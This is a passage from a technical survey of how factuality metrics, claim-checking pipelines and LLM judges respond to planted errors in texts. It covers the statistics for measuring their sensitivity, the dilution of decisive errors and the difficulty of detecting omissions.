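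If a judge gives all five versions the same score, tau-b and Pearson's $r$ are undefined because calculating them requires dividing by zero. In practice the text is then left out of the average, which Deutsch and colleagues call the "NaN problem", after "not a number". If a judge gives all versions of 60 texts a 5 and orders the versions of another 40 perfectly, the average correlation is −1 because it includes only those 40 texts, although the judge missed every error in the other 60. Deutsch and colleagues found that they could greatly raise a translation metric's average correlation by rounding its scores to a few values, because difficult sentences then dropped out.

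One remedy is to count a constant score as a correlation of 0, which would make the average in this example −0.4. Deutsch and colleagues object that this penalizes a metric for ties even when the human ratings are also tied. That objection doesn't apply to planted errors if each error level contains more errors than the last. *ChartGenEval* (Lin, 2026), which tests metrics for computer-generated rhythm-game levels, counts a constant response as zero sensitivity.

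### Comparing each altered text with its original

With one original and one altered copy, there is no curve to fit, and the simplest statistic is the detection rate, the share of pairs in which the altered text scores lower. It ignores the size of the drop, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 0.5. It also treats a tie and a rise as equal failures. A metric that returns random numbers and never ties has a detection rate of 50%. A judge that scores the altered text lower in 40% of pairs and gives both texts the same score in the other 60% has a detection rate of only 40%, although it is clearly better than the random metric.

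Reporting wins, ties and losses separately solves this. A win is a pair in which the original scores higher, and a loss is one in which the altered text does. Farrow and colleagues report all three shares and also combine them into one number, the paired AUROC, which gives half credit for a tie. With $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses in $N$ pairs,

$$\text{paired AUROC}=\frac{W+\tfrac12T}{N}=\frac12+\frac{W-L}{2N}$$

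A value of 1 means that the original always wins, and 0.5 means that wins and losses are equally common. The random metric gets 0.5 and the judge gets 0.7. The second form of the equation shows that the value depends only on the difference between wins and losses. A paired AUROC of 0.6 could therefore come from a metric with 20% wins and 80% ties, which rarely responds but is never wrong when it does, or from one with 60% wins and 40% losses, which always responds but is often wrong. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, Farrow and colleagues found a paired AUROC of 0.599, which means that wins exceeded losses by about 20 percentage points, with ties the most common result.

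The paired AUROC is closer to the detection rate than to the ordinary area under the ROC curve, which compares texts across all topics. The ordinary area also depends on the test set. Ma and colleagues report areas of 50% to 70% on their pairs with a single small edit, and mostly 70% to 90% on two sets of natural summaries.

The two metrics from the first table show how these statistics relate to the slope. Suppose one claim in a text becomes false and the metric's verdicts on the other claims do not change. The score falls if the metric would have accepted the true claim but rejects the false one. It rises if the metric would have rejected the true claim but accepts the false one. If the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities are:

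| Result | $a=0.9$, $b=0.3$ | $a=0.9$, $b=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text scores lower | 63% | 13.5% |
| Tie | 34% | 78% |
| Altered text scores higher | 3% | 8.5% |
| Paired AUROC | 0.80 | 0.525 |

In each column, wins minus losses equals $a-b$, the size of the slope. This holds even if the verdicts are not independent, because the difference depends only on how often the metric accepts each version of the claim. With one planted error per text, the paired AUROC therefore contains the same information as the slope, but it doesn't show how many points the error takes off the score, because a 10-point drop in a short text and a 1-point drop in a long one both count as a win.

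### Flags and false alarms

Some evaluators return a label, such as "unsafe" or "contains an error", instead of a score. The share of altered texts they flag is a poor measure of sensitivity on its own, because an evaluator that flags every text would reach 100%.

Ghafouri corrects for this with paired discrimination, a statistic taken from Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*. Of $n$ pairs, let $n_{\text{alt}}$ be the number in which the evaluator flags only the altered text, and $n_{\text{orig}}$ the number in which it flags only the original. Then

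$$\Delta=\frac{n_{\text{alt}}-n_{\text{orig}}}{n}$$

A metric's response to false content, $\Delta$, is the rate at which it flags altered texts minus the rate at which it flags their originals. In one of Ghafouri's tests, LLM judges were given only an AI agent's final answer, without the steps behind it. They flagged 56% of the correct records. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, $\Delta$ was −0.01, so the judges flagged faulty records about as often as correct ones.

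The exact McNemar test checks whether $\Delta$ differs from 0 using only the pairs in which the evaluator flags one text but not the other, since the rest show no difference. If the planted errors had no effect, the flagged text in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be the original or the altered one, like a coin toss. Mohammadi had 50 pairs for one judge and one type of error. The judge flagged only the original in three pairs and only the altered text in none, so $\Delta$ was −0.06. Three coin tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25 and the negative result could easily be chance.

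Paired discrimination, $\Delta$, is the share of altered texts flagged minus the share of originals flagged, so it doesn't show the false alarm rate. An evaluator that flags 60% of altered texts and no originals has a $\Delta$ of 0.60, and so does one that flags 95% of altered texts and 35% of originals. In a collection where 1% of texts contain an error, all of the first evaluator's warnings would be correct, but only about 3% of the second's. Studies need to report both flag rates along with $\Delta$.

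The problem with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is that it depends on how many of the claims are false. The weaker metric in the tables accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 15% of false ones. If 10% of the claims are false, its accuracy is 82.5%, even though it misses most of the false claims. If half are false, its accuracy is 52.5%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro recall, the unweighted average of the rates at which a metric accepts true claims and rejects false ones, doesn't depend on how common each class is. For this metric, it is 52.5% in both cases.

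### Why a flag for any error levels off

A flag may also stop changing as errors accumulate, even if the evaluator checks each claim equally well at every error level. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests for language models, includes a test that counts an answer as accurate only if the given document supports every claim that needs its support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate, and further unsupported claims don't change the result.

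Suppose a text has $n$ claims, $k$ of them false, and the evaluator flags the text if it rejects at least one claim. The text escapes the flag only if the evaluator accepts all $n-k$ true claims and all $k$ false ones. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag})=1-a^{\,n-k}\,b^{\,k}$$

For a text of 10 claims and the stronger metric ($a=0.9$, $b=0.3$), the results are:

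| False claims | Expected share accepted | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 | 84% | 88% |
| 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 3 | 72% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 99.6% |

Each new error divides the text's chance of escaping the flag by three, so after two errors the flag rate can barely rise. The share of accepted claims keeps falling by 6 points per error. An experimenter who planted two, three and four errors and looked only at the flag rate might conclude that the evaluator was insensitive, even though it was rejecting 70% of the false claims. The flag rate also magnifies false alarms. In the first row, a false alarm rate of 10% per claim becomes 65% for the whole text, and it rises further as texts get longer.

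A flag is still better when a single error makes an answer unacceptable. Wanner and colleagues, for example, report the share of answers with at least one vital claim wrong, along with the usual scores based on shares of claims.

### How many texts a test needs

A small average drop can be real or noise, and using more texts makes it easier to tell which. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing differences on the same items when comparing two language models. The same calculation works for pairs of original and altered texts. The standard error of the average difference is $s_d/\sqrt n$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and $n$ is the number of pairs.

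Before running a test, one can calculate how many pairs it needs. Suppose the smallest drop that matters is 3 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12 points. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result at the 5% level if the drop is real. The number of pairs is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times12}{3}\right)^2\approx126$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the drop quadruples the required number of pairs, which matters for long texts. In the *FActScore* study's biographies, which have about 35 claims each, one false claim would lower the score of a metric with $a-b=0.6$ by only 1.7 points on average, and with the same scatter the test would need about 385 pairs.

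Pairing each altered text with its original greatly reduces the number of texts needed. If the scores of both originals and altered texts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the differences within pairs can have a standard deviation of only 12, because a text that scores high before the edit usually scores high afterwards. If the altered texts came from different originals, the same test would need about 700 texts in each group. Even large test sets can leave small differences unresolved. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

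These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which is not true if several altered texts come from the same original. A hundred originals with four altered copies each provide 400 comparisons but less information than 400 separate originals. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustered errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones. Ghafouri accounts for the grouping by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with all their records, and recalculating the result each time.

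LLM judges can also give the same text different scores on different runs. Scoring each text several times and averaging reduces this noise, but it can't replace a larger number of originals. Testing many error types separately also makes false positives more likely. If a metric responded to none of the 22 error categories used by Doddapaneni and colleagues, on average about one would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

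### When the score does not fall significantly

A non-significant result doesn't show that a metric is insensitive. Suppose 30 pairs show an average drop of 2 points, again with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a drop of about 6, so the data are consistent both with a metric that doesn't respond to the errors and with one that responds strongly. With 30 pairs, the chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points is only about 28%.

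Showing that a response is negligible requires an equivalence test. Before the test, the experimenter decides what size of change is too small to matter, for example less than 2 points in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the data rule out a larger change if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within this margin. If 400 pairs show an average drop of 0.3 points, the interval runs from a rise of 0.7 to a drop of 1.3, and the experimenter can conclude that any response is smaller than 2 points. The 30 pairs above show neither that the metric responds nor that its response is negligible. If the true change is zero, a test with this margin needs about 309 pairs for 80% power.

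The margin for calling a response negligible has to be small compared with the drop a good metric would show. If one planted error should lower the score by 3 points, a margin of 3 points is useless, because a nearly perfect response would count as negligible. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would allow almost any conclusion. Ghafouri set a margin of 0.05 in advance for paired discrimination. For the judges that saw only unchanged final answers, the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.00, which is inside the margin. This is expected, because the altered and original records looked identical to them.

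Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies similar methods to tests for changes in a model's behavior after further training. He trains models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. He also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much the results vary by chance. The equivalent for a factuality metric would be to score the same originals twice. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change the test could have missed.

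### Acceptance rules

A drop in the score doesn't show that a metric detects errors if harmless edits cause a similar drop. Some experimenters set rules in advance that a metric must respond to errors but not to changes that shouldn't matter. Lin accepts a metric for rhythm-game levels only if its score falls as the planted fault gets stronger, the score is lower at the greatest strength than in a matched control, and the metric passes every relevant check with a harmless change, such as moving the notes and the music together by one second. Because there are ten main tests, Lin uses 99.5% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%.

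The expected response is supported if the intervals for both the trend and the final drop lie entirely below zero and the controls pass. It is contradicted if either interval lies entirely at or above zero. Any other result is inconclusive, so that a small or noisy test doesn't count as proof that a metric doesn't work.

A similar rule for factuality metrics could require the score to fall by a set minimum for every 10% of claims made false, and to stay within an equivalence margin when the edits leave every fact unchanged. The minimum matters because Lin's conditions concern only the direction of the response. With enough texts, even the metric that drops from 90% to 86% when four-fifths of the claims are false would meet them.

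## Do factuality scores fall as more errors are added?

Most factuality scores fall on average as errors accumulate, but how far depends on the metric and the kind of error, and a few scores rise. Gabriel and colleagues showed this early with older summarization metrics. They proposed five conditions for a factuality metric:

- Boundedness: a summary's score lies between that of a random, unrelated summary (the lower bound) and that of the original summary (the upper bound).
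- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- Robustness: this holds for different kinds of error.
- Generality: it also holds for different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments of factuality.

They tested ten metrics on 500 summaries from each of three datasets: XSUM (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles), CNN/DailyMail (longer news summaries) and SAMSUM (summaries of conversations). The metrics were four versions of ROUGE, three question-answering scores, BERTScore and two versions of BLANC, which is based on guessing hidden words. They planted at most one, two or three errors in each summary. These were either entity errors (wrong names and pronouns) or other errors (negated verbs and antonyms).

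### Large drops, small drops and a rise

The table gives the average fall in score on XSUM from the original summaries to the third error level, as a share of the distance between the two bounds.

| Metric | Entity errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| FEQA (question answering) | 45% | 7% |
| SummaQA-F1 (question answering) | 32% | 8% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 14% |
| BLANC-Help | 13% | less than 1% |
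| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 5% | rise of 6% |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 3% | 2% |

BERTScore, for example, fell by 0.55 of a possible 3.68 points (about 15%) after entity errors. These shares have no correct value, because a summary with two wrong details is still closer to the article than an unrelated one, but they show which errors a metric responds to. FEQA fell more than six times as far after entity errors as after other errors. On CNN/DailyMail and SAMSUM, it fell by 34% and 47% of its range after entity errors, and by only 5% to 6% after other errors. The summaries contained slightly more entity errors than other errors (1.61 on average, against 1.28), but this explains little of the difference.

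This may be because the answers FEQA compares are often names. In one of Gabriel and colleagues' example summaries, Charlotte Thomson bought an old toilet block with a sea view. If another name replaces hers, the answer to a question about the buyer no longer matches the article. If the summary states that she did not buy it, the model may still find her name in the article when asked who did not buy the toilet block, so the answers match. BERTScore compares all the words, so changing a verb lowers the score about as much as changing a name.

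ROUGE-1 probably rose because negating a verb adds "not", and sometimes "did", to the summary. In this test, ROUGE compares the summary with the whole article, and most articles contain those words, so the overlap grows. On XSUM, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 10.61 for the original summaries to 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 at the three error levels. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, also rose. ROUGE-2 ended lower on all three datasets, probably because an inserted "not" splits pairs of words that the summary shared with the article.

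### The same metrics on summaries written by a model

For the fifth condition, Gabriel and colleagues had the language model T5 write 250 summaries each for XSUM and SAMSUM, and annotators recorded the errors in them. Metrics whose scores had correlated almost perfectly with the level of planted errors hardly correlated with the level of error in these summaries. On XSUM, the strongest correlation was BERTScore's −0.17, so the level of error accounts for about 3% of the variation in its scores. FEQA, the metric most sensitive to planted entity errors, had a correlation of 0.04, meaning that its scores rose slightly with more errors. On SAMSUM, the strongest correlation was SummaQA-F1's −0.14, and BERTScore's was 0.03.

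Comparing these correlations with the ones near −1.00 for planted errors exaggerates the difference, because the planted-error correlations were calculated from averages, while these were calculated from single summaries that also differ in topic, length and style. The labels were also noisy, which pushes a correlation towards zero even if the metric is good. Three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 on 30 trial summaries (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a single annotator labelled the rest.

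Gabriel and colleagues conclude that planted errors are useful for finding weak metrics. On XSUM, for example, ROUGE-1 scores rose with the number of errors in both tests, though the correlation of 0.07 on the model's summaries could easily be due to chance. But a metric can do well on planted errors and still fail on errors a model makes itself, as FEQA did.

### A checker can miss errors that its training left out

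In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested six factuality checkers that decide whether an article supports a sentence. They varied the kind of error rather than the number of errors. They used simple rules to replace words with antonyms, edit numbers, replace names or cut out clauses. Cutting out a clause should leave a true sentence true. Applying these four changes to six collections of sentences produced 24 test sets.

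One of the checkers, FactCC, is a classifier trained on artificially altered sentences. It correctly judged 86% of the sentences in one collection of model-written summaries. When the rules replaced words in that collection with antonyms, making every sentence false, it recognized only 13% as false. When they replaced names instead, its accuracy was 87%. FactCC's training data had included swapped names but no antonyms. Chen and colleagues retrained it on half of the original data plus about 35,000 new examples of their four changes. The retrained version recognized 80% of the antonym errors, compared with 9% for a version trained without the new examples.

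A high detection rate can also be misleading. FactCC was right only 41% of the time on summaries written by people, but 63% of the time after the antonym replacements. Chen and colleagues explain that FactCC tended to reject heavily reworded sentences, so its accuracy rose when the replacements made those sentences false.

### Claim-checking pipelines and LLM judges

Gharsallah and colleagues tested the metrics now in common use on the levels A0 to A4 built at EURECOM, which contain more changes per text than the earlier tests. They scored 500 answers, five versions for each of 100 questions. Six LLMs served as judges. The alternatives were RAGAS's factual correctness score, for which GPT-4o mini split the answers into claims and checked them, and a cheaper variant in which an LLM only split the texts and an NLI classifier checked the claims. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters,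 the numbers a model learns in training.

| Method | Model | Pearson's $r$ | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| LLM and NLI classifier | Gemma 3, 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| LLM and NLI classifier | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4, 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Gemma 3, 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
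| Judge | Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

All three claim-checking pipelines did better than all six judges on both statistics. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for tau is −0.88 to −0.84 for the best judge and −0.96 to −0.92 for the weakest pipeline.

The average RAGAS score also fell, from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4. Gharsallah and colleagues note that this matches the 20% of facts that remain correct at A4. The match may be partly coincidental, because that percentage covers only the phrases their pipeline selected. Facts outside those phrases stay true, which raises the score, but a claim that contains two selected phrases becomes false when either one changes, which lowers it. The curve for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade answers with rubrics, was much flatter. It often marked down correct answers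 or gave false ones too much credit.

### Why did the judges do worse?

One possible reason is that the judges had to give a whole number from 1 to 5, whereas a score based on claims can take many values. Tau is stronger than Pearson's $r$ for every method, which suggests that tau compares the five versions of each answer separately while $r$ pools all 500 answers. If so, tied grades matter a lot. If the table reports tau-b, a judge that never grades a worse version above a better one but uses only three different grades for the five versions would get a tau of −0.84 or −0.89, depending on how the ties fall. The best judge's tau was −0.86, which is between these two values.

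The rubric made ties hard to avoid. It gave a 5 to a fully accurate answer and a 4 to a factually correct one with very minor omissions or imprecisions. A judge that followed this literally could grade the four altered versions only 1, 2 or 3, so at least two of them had to share a grade. The best possible tau-b was then −0.95, about the same as the pipelines' results.

Ties explain much less of the gap in Pearson's $r$. A judge that gave every set of answers the grades 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1 would still have an $r$ of −0.96. The best judges reach only −0.74, so most of their gap must come from grading answers at the same level differently on different questions. Some of those differences may be justified. The answer to the question itself becomes false at A1 in some sets and at A4 in others, so a judge that gives extra weight to this error should not grade all A1 answers alike.

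*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the rating scale directly, using ten newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges and people rated how positive or how toxic the same sentences were. On scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, the judges' ratings differed from the mean human rating by an average of 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. On two coarser scales, each with seven values, the difference was 0.55. Part of that gap arose because judges rated toxicity too high on one of the coarser scales, which ran from −3 to 3. Finer scales therefore seem to help a little, but the experiment did not include ratings of factuality.

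Model size is a weaker explanation. The largest judge was the best, but the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, had a better tau than the one with 24 billion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a tau of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as part of a pipeline. The comparison is not quite fair, because Llama has an easier job in the pipeline, where it only splits the text and the NLI classifier checks whether the claims are true. Still, it shows that a large judge can do worse than a pipeline built on the same model. RAGAS used GPT-4o mini, which was not tested as a judge, so the gap between RAGAS and the judges may come from the method, the model or both.

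The reference answer can't explain why the pipelines did better, because both methods had one. The judge's prompt included a correct answer labeled as deserving a 5, and RAGAS also compared its claims with the correct answer. But the reference probably made the task easier for both methods. The altered answers keep most of the original's content, so finding the errors mostly means comparing two similar texts. The results don't show how well the judges would have ranked the same answers from their own knowledge.

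The judges' age matters more. The experiments date from 2025, and Gharsallah and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before they answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten newer judges a reference answer, and these judges classified answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect with an average accuracy of 96.5%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the judges' own verdicts set the correct label wherever at least 90% of the judge setups agreed, and people labeled only the remaining 47 items.

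Judging whether an answer is correct is also a different task from grading how much of it is false. A judge could notice an error in every altered answer and still give the same grade to one with three errors and one with six. The newer models also differ in how they fail, with the share of a judge's mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer varying by up to 56 percentage points depending on the model. The EURECOM results are good evidence about six older models with one rubric. Finding out whether the gap persists would require giving current models the same answers, ideally with a finer scale or an instruction to list the errors before grading.

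### One, two and many errors in CT reports

Tests with only one or two errors can make metrics look more alike than they are. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one, two or "multiple" errors into radiologists' reports on chest CT scans, then used eight metrics to compare each altered report with its original. One metric, GREEN, uses a language model trained to find errors in radiology reports. Another, F1-RadGraph, extracts the findings and the relations between them from both reports, and measures how well they match. The table shows how far these two scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

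| Metric | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.605 |
| F1-RadGraph | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.397 |

F1-RadGraph fell slightly further than GREEN with one or two errors, but GREEN fell much further with multiple errors. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many errors "multiple" means, so the slope of the last step is unknown. If each further error had lowered the score as much as the first two did on average, F1-RadGraph would have reached its final value after about five errors and GREEN only after nine or ten. Both metrics scored the same reports, so at least one of them can't have fallen linearly with the number of errors.

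At the highest error level, the metrics rank in the same order as they do by correlation with expert ratings. Clinicians rated 175 model-written reports on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their ratings and F1-RadGraph 0.53, while general text metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. A test with only one error per report would have put F1-RadGraph slightly ahead of GREEN.

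BERTScore fell by only 0.02 even with multiple errors, and Sharma and colleagues call it the least sensitive of the eight metrics. It is hard to tell how small that drop is without a score for an unrelated report. On XSUM, BERTScore's entire range was less than 0.04 on the same scale, although there it compared summaries with articles. The planted errors are another weakness, because most of them swapped left and right or negated a finding, and no one independently checked that the model had planted the errors it was asked to.

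### Amount of change and seriousness

A score can fall from one level to the next because the text contains more errors, because the errors are worse, or only because more of the wording has changed. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) unintentionally separated these causes when they rewrote four chest X-ray reports at five levels of severity. They scored the reports with nine metrics, including GREEN, BERTScore and BLEU, which counts runs of words shared with the original.

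| Group | Content of the rewritten report |
|---|---|
| 0 | Changes of style only |
| 1 | Minor errors that would not affect treatment |
| 2 | One error that could affect treatment |
| 3 | Several such errors, usually three |
| 4 | A statement that contradicts another part of the report |

The average scores of all nine metrics fell from group 0 to 1 and from group 2 to 3, but rose from group 1 to 2 and from group 3 to 4, although the reports had become worse. Li and colleagues attribute the rises to the size of the edits. The minor errors in group 1 often changed more words than the serious error in group 2. One edit in group 1 turned "mild cardiomegaly" into "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", which replaced most of the phrase but hardly changed its meaning. An edit in group 2 moved a finding to different lobes of the lungs by changing only a few words. Similarly, the contradictions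 in group 4 took a sentence or less, while the errors in group 3 were spread over the whole report.

Each group has only four reports, and all nine metrics score the same reports, so their results are not independent. Still, the pattern points to a risk for any test that uses levels of error severity. If the more serious levels also contain more rewording, a metric that responds only to wording will appear to track factuality.

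*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) found a similar problem with BLEU on a much larger scale. Three open-weight models rewrote reference texts for question answering, summarization and translation at six levels, from a paraphrase (level 0) to severe hallucination (level 5). BLEU tracked the levels poorly or even in the wrong direction, and it did worse when it counted longer runs of words. This may be because paraphrasing a correct sentence breaks up long runs of words, while a single false detail leaves most of them intact. The metric chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, did about as well as metrics based on trained language models. It gives partial credit when a paraphrase uses another form of the same word.

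Eigler and colleagues also checked whether such tests and human ratings favor the same metrics. They ranked the metrics by how well they tracked the added errors, and again by how well they agreed with people's ratings of texts produced by real systems. For questions in Czech, the two rankings had a correlation of up to 0.96. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on which model added the errors and how it was prompted, so these choices can change how the metrics rank.

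### Which errors lower which scores

Besides the five severity groups, Li and colleagues created a larger set of paired reports, with the two reports in each pair differing by one kind of error. The table gives the average scores for clinically serious errors in four areas: the location, severity and description of a finding, and its change since an earlier scan. Each average covers 40 pairs, and a lower score means the metric penalized the error more.

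| Metric | Wrong detail | Invented finding | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (entailment) | 61 | 70 | 93 |
| GREEN | 69 | 80 | 76 |
| BLEU | 87 | 84 | 75 |

Of the three metrics, AlignScore responded most strongly to wrong details and invented findings but barely to omissions, since a report that leaves out a finding can still be fully supported by the original. BLEU showed the reverse pattern because deleting a sentence removes many matching words, while changing "left" to "right" removes only a few. GREEN responded to all three kinds of error.

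Wrong names lower scores most consistently across the experiments. Gabriel and colleagues tested ten metrics on three datasets, and in every case the summaries with the most entity errors scored lower on average than the originals. Negations and antonyms lower scores less reliably. Together they barely changed the question-answering scores, and they raised ROUGE-1 on news summaries. FactCC also missed most antonyms until its training included them.

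Metrics that split a text into claims and check each one followed the amount of false content most closely, partly because they count claims and the EURECOM levels are based on counting changed facts. The older LLM judges usually put the versions in roughly the right order but spaced them less evenly. Word overlap and BERTScore mostly followed how much the wording had changed, so their scores fall as errors are added only when the harmless differences between the texts stay small.

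## Why can a decisive error barely change the score?

Counting claims tracks the amount of false content well, but it gives a decisive error no more weight than a trivial one. If a text has $n$ claims and the metric labels them all correctly, making one true claim false lowers the score by $1/n$, so each error counts for less in a longer text. Adding true background therefore raises a wrong answer's score. For example, a five-claim answer that gets only the central claim wrong scores 80%, but it scores 95% with 15 more true claims on the same topic.

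### Dilution in VITALERRORS

To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues built VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions with three answers each. GPT-4o wrote a normal one-paragraph answer, then made one copy without the most important piece of information and another in which that piece was false. For 3,000 of the questions, a correct answer must contain one particular fact. One is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the first sentence of the normal answer identifies him as Apache. One copy omits that sentence, and the other replaces "Apache" with "Sioux". The other questions are open-ended, such as requests for a biography.

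The table gives the results, in percent, for the single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues propose the scores based on "vital" information as the remedy.

| Score | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital facts from the source that the answer includes | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
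| Answers flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

The normal answers average 22.4 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points. FActScore fell by 6 points, or about 1.3 claims, because one edit can falsify several claims. For example, "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" has two songwriters, and the altered copy of the answer about who wrote it gets both wrong. Even so, a model that got the key fact wrong every time would score only 6 points below one that got it right. The model with the wrong key facts could also outrank one that answers every question correctly but makes two more mistakes per answer in the background details.

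The error lowers the score more when only the start of an answer is scored. Wanner and colleagues recalculated FActScore using only the first claim, then the first two, and so on. For answers with a wrong key fact, this running score starts at around 60% and rises as background claims are added to the average.

When the key fact was missing, FActScore did not fall. Deleting a true claim removes it from both the number of supported claims and the total. The shortened answers had about five fewer claims than the normal ones, and the score stayed level because the deleted claims were supported about as often as the rest.

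### Scoring only the vital claims

The proposed VITAL metrics add one step to FActScore, in which GPT-4o reads the question and the list of claims and labels each claim vital, okay or less important. It is instructed to ignore whether the claims are true, so a wrong answer to the question still counts as vital. The first VITAL score is the share of vital claims that are supported.

On single-answer questions, this score fell by 24 points when the key fact was wrong, four times as much as FActScore. The normal answers contain 4.3 vital claims on average, so the $1/n$ rule predicts a drop of 23 points. The error is still diluted, but over fewer claims. On open-ended questions, where answers average 11.3 vital claims, the score fell only from 82.7 to 75.4, while FActScore fell from 83.6 to 78.8. A biography has no single key fact, so labelling claims by importance helps much less.

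Flagging every response that has an unsupported vital claim avoids the averaging. This flag caught 89.5% of the single-answer responses with a wrong key fact, but it also flagged 45% of the normal ones. The normal responses were unedited GPT-4o output, so some of those flags may be right, while others may reflect gaps in the source documents or mistakes in checking. The flag is still hard to use on its own, because if one response in ten had a planted error and the rest resembled the normal ones, fewer than one flag in five would point to a planted error.

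GPT-4o also judged importance twice, first when it chose which fact to remove or falsify and again when it labelled the claims. If it tends to pick the same fact both times, the VITAL scores will look more sensitive in this test than they would be to errors in the facts users care about most. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may carry the model's biases, and they leave open how much weight each claim should get.

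Restricting the score to vital claims does not help detect omissions. In the example about the song, the shortened answer no longer names any songwriter, so GPT-4o labelled none of its claims vital and there was nothing left to score. For the last two rows of the table, GPT-4o instead lists the vital facts in the source documents and checks whether the answer includes them. The average share included fell by almost half when the key fact was missing, but the corresponding flag rate rose only from 54% to 68%.

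### Omitted facts

A method that checks only the claims in a text can't find omissions, because that requires knowing what the text should have contained. An LLM judge that reads the source has that information but often fails to use it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete poem and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models had F1 scores between 30% and 74%. When the copy had extra lines instead, all three scored about 99.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Consistent with this explanation, marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably. An evaluator can't add these placeholders because it doesn't know where the gaps are.

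In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in clinical notes that AI tools draft from consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the altered note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contains an added or changed one. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact.

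Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and the note. They differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. The judges scored the altered note below its original in 79% to 94% of pairs when facts had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when facts had been omitted. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Asking about completeness mostly made the judges more likely to fault any note, complete or not. The two versions that gave verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

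Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

Fox and colleagues detected omissions better when they replaced the open question of whether anything was missing with a list of specific questions. In their pipeline, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then decides whether the note contains each fact. On 131 held-out omissions, the pipeline put 79% of pairs in the right order, again counting ties as half, compared with 57% for a plain judge asked for one score. A judge that received a similar list but still gave a single score reached only 63%, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts.

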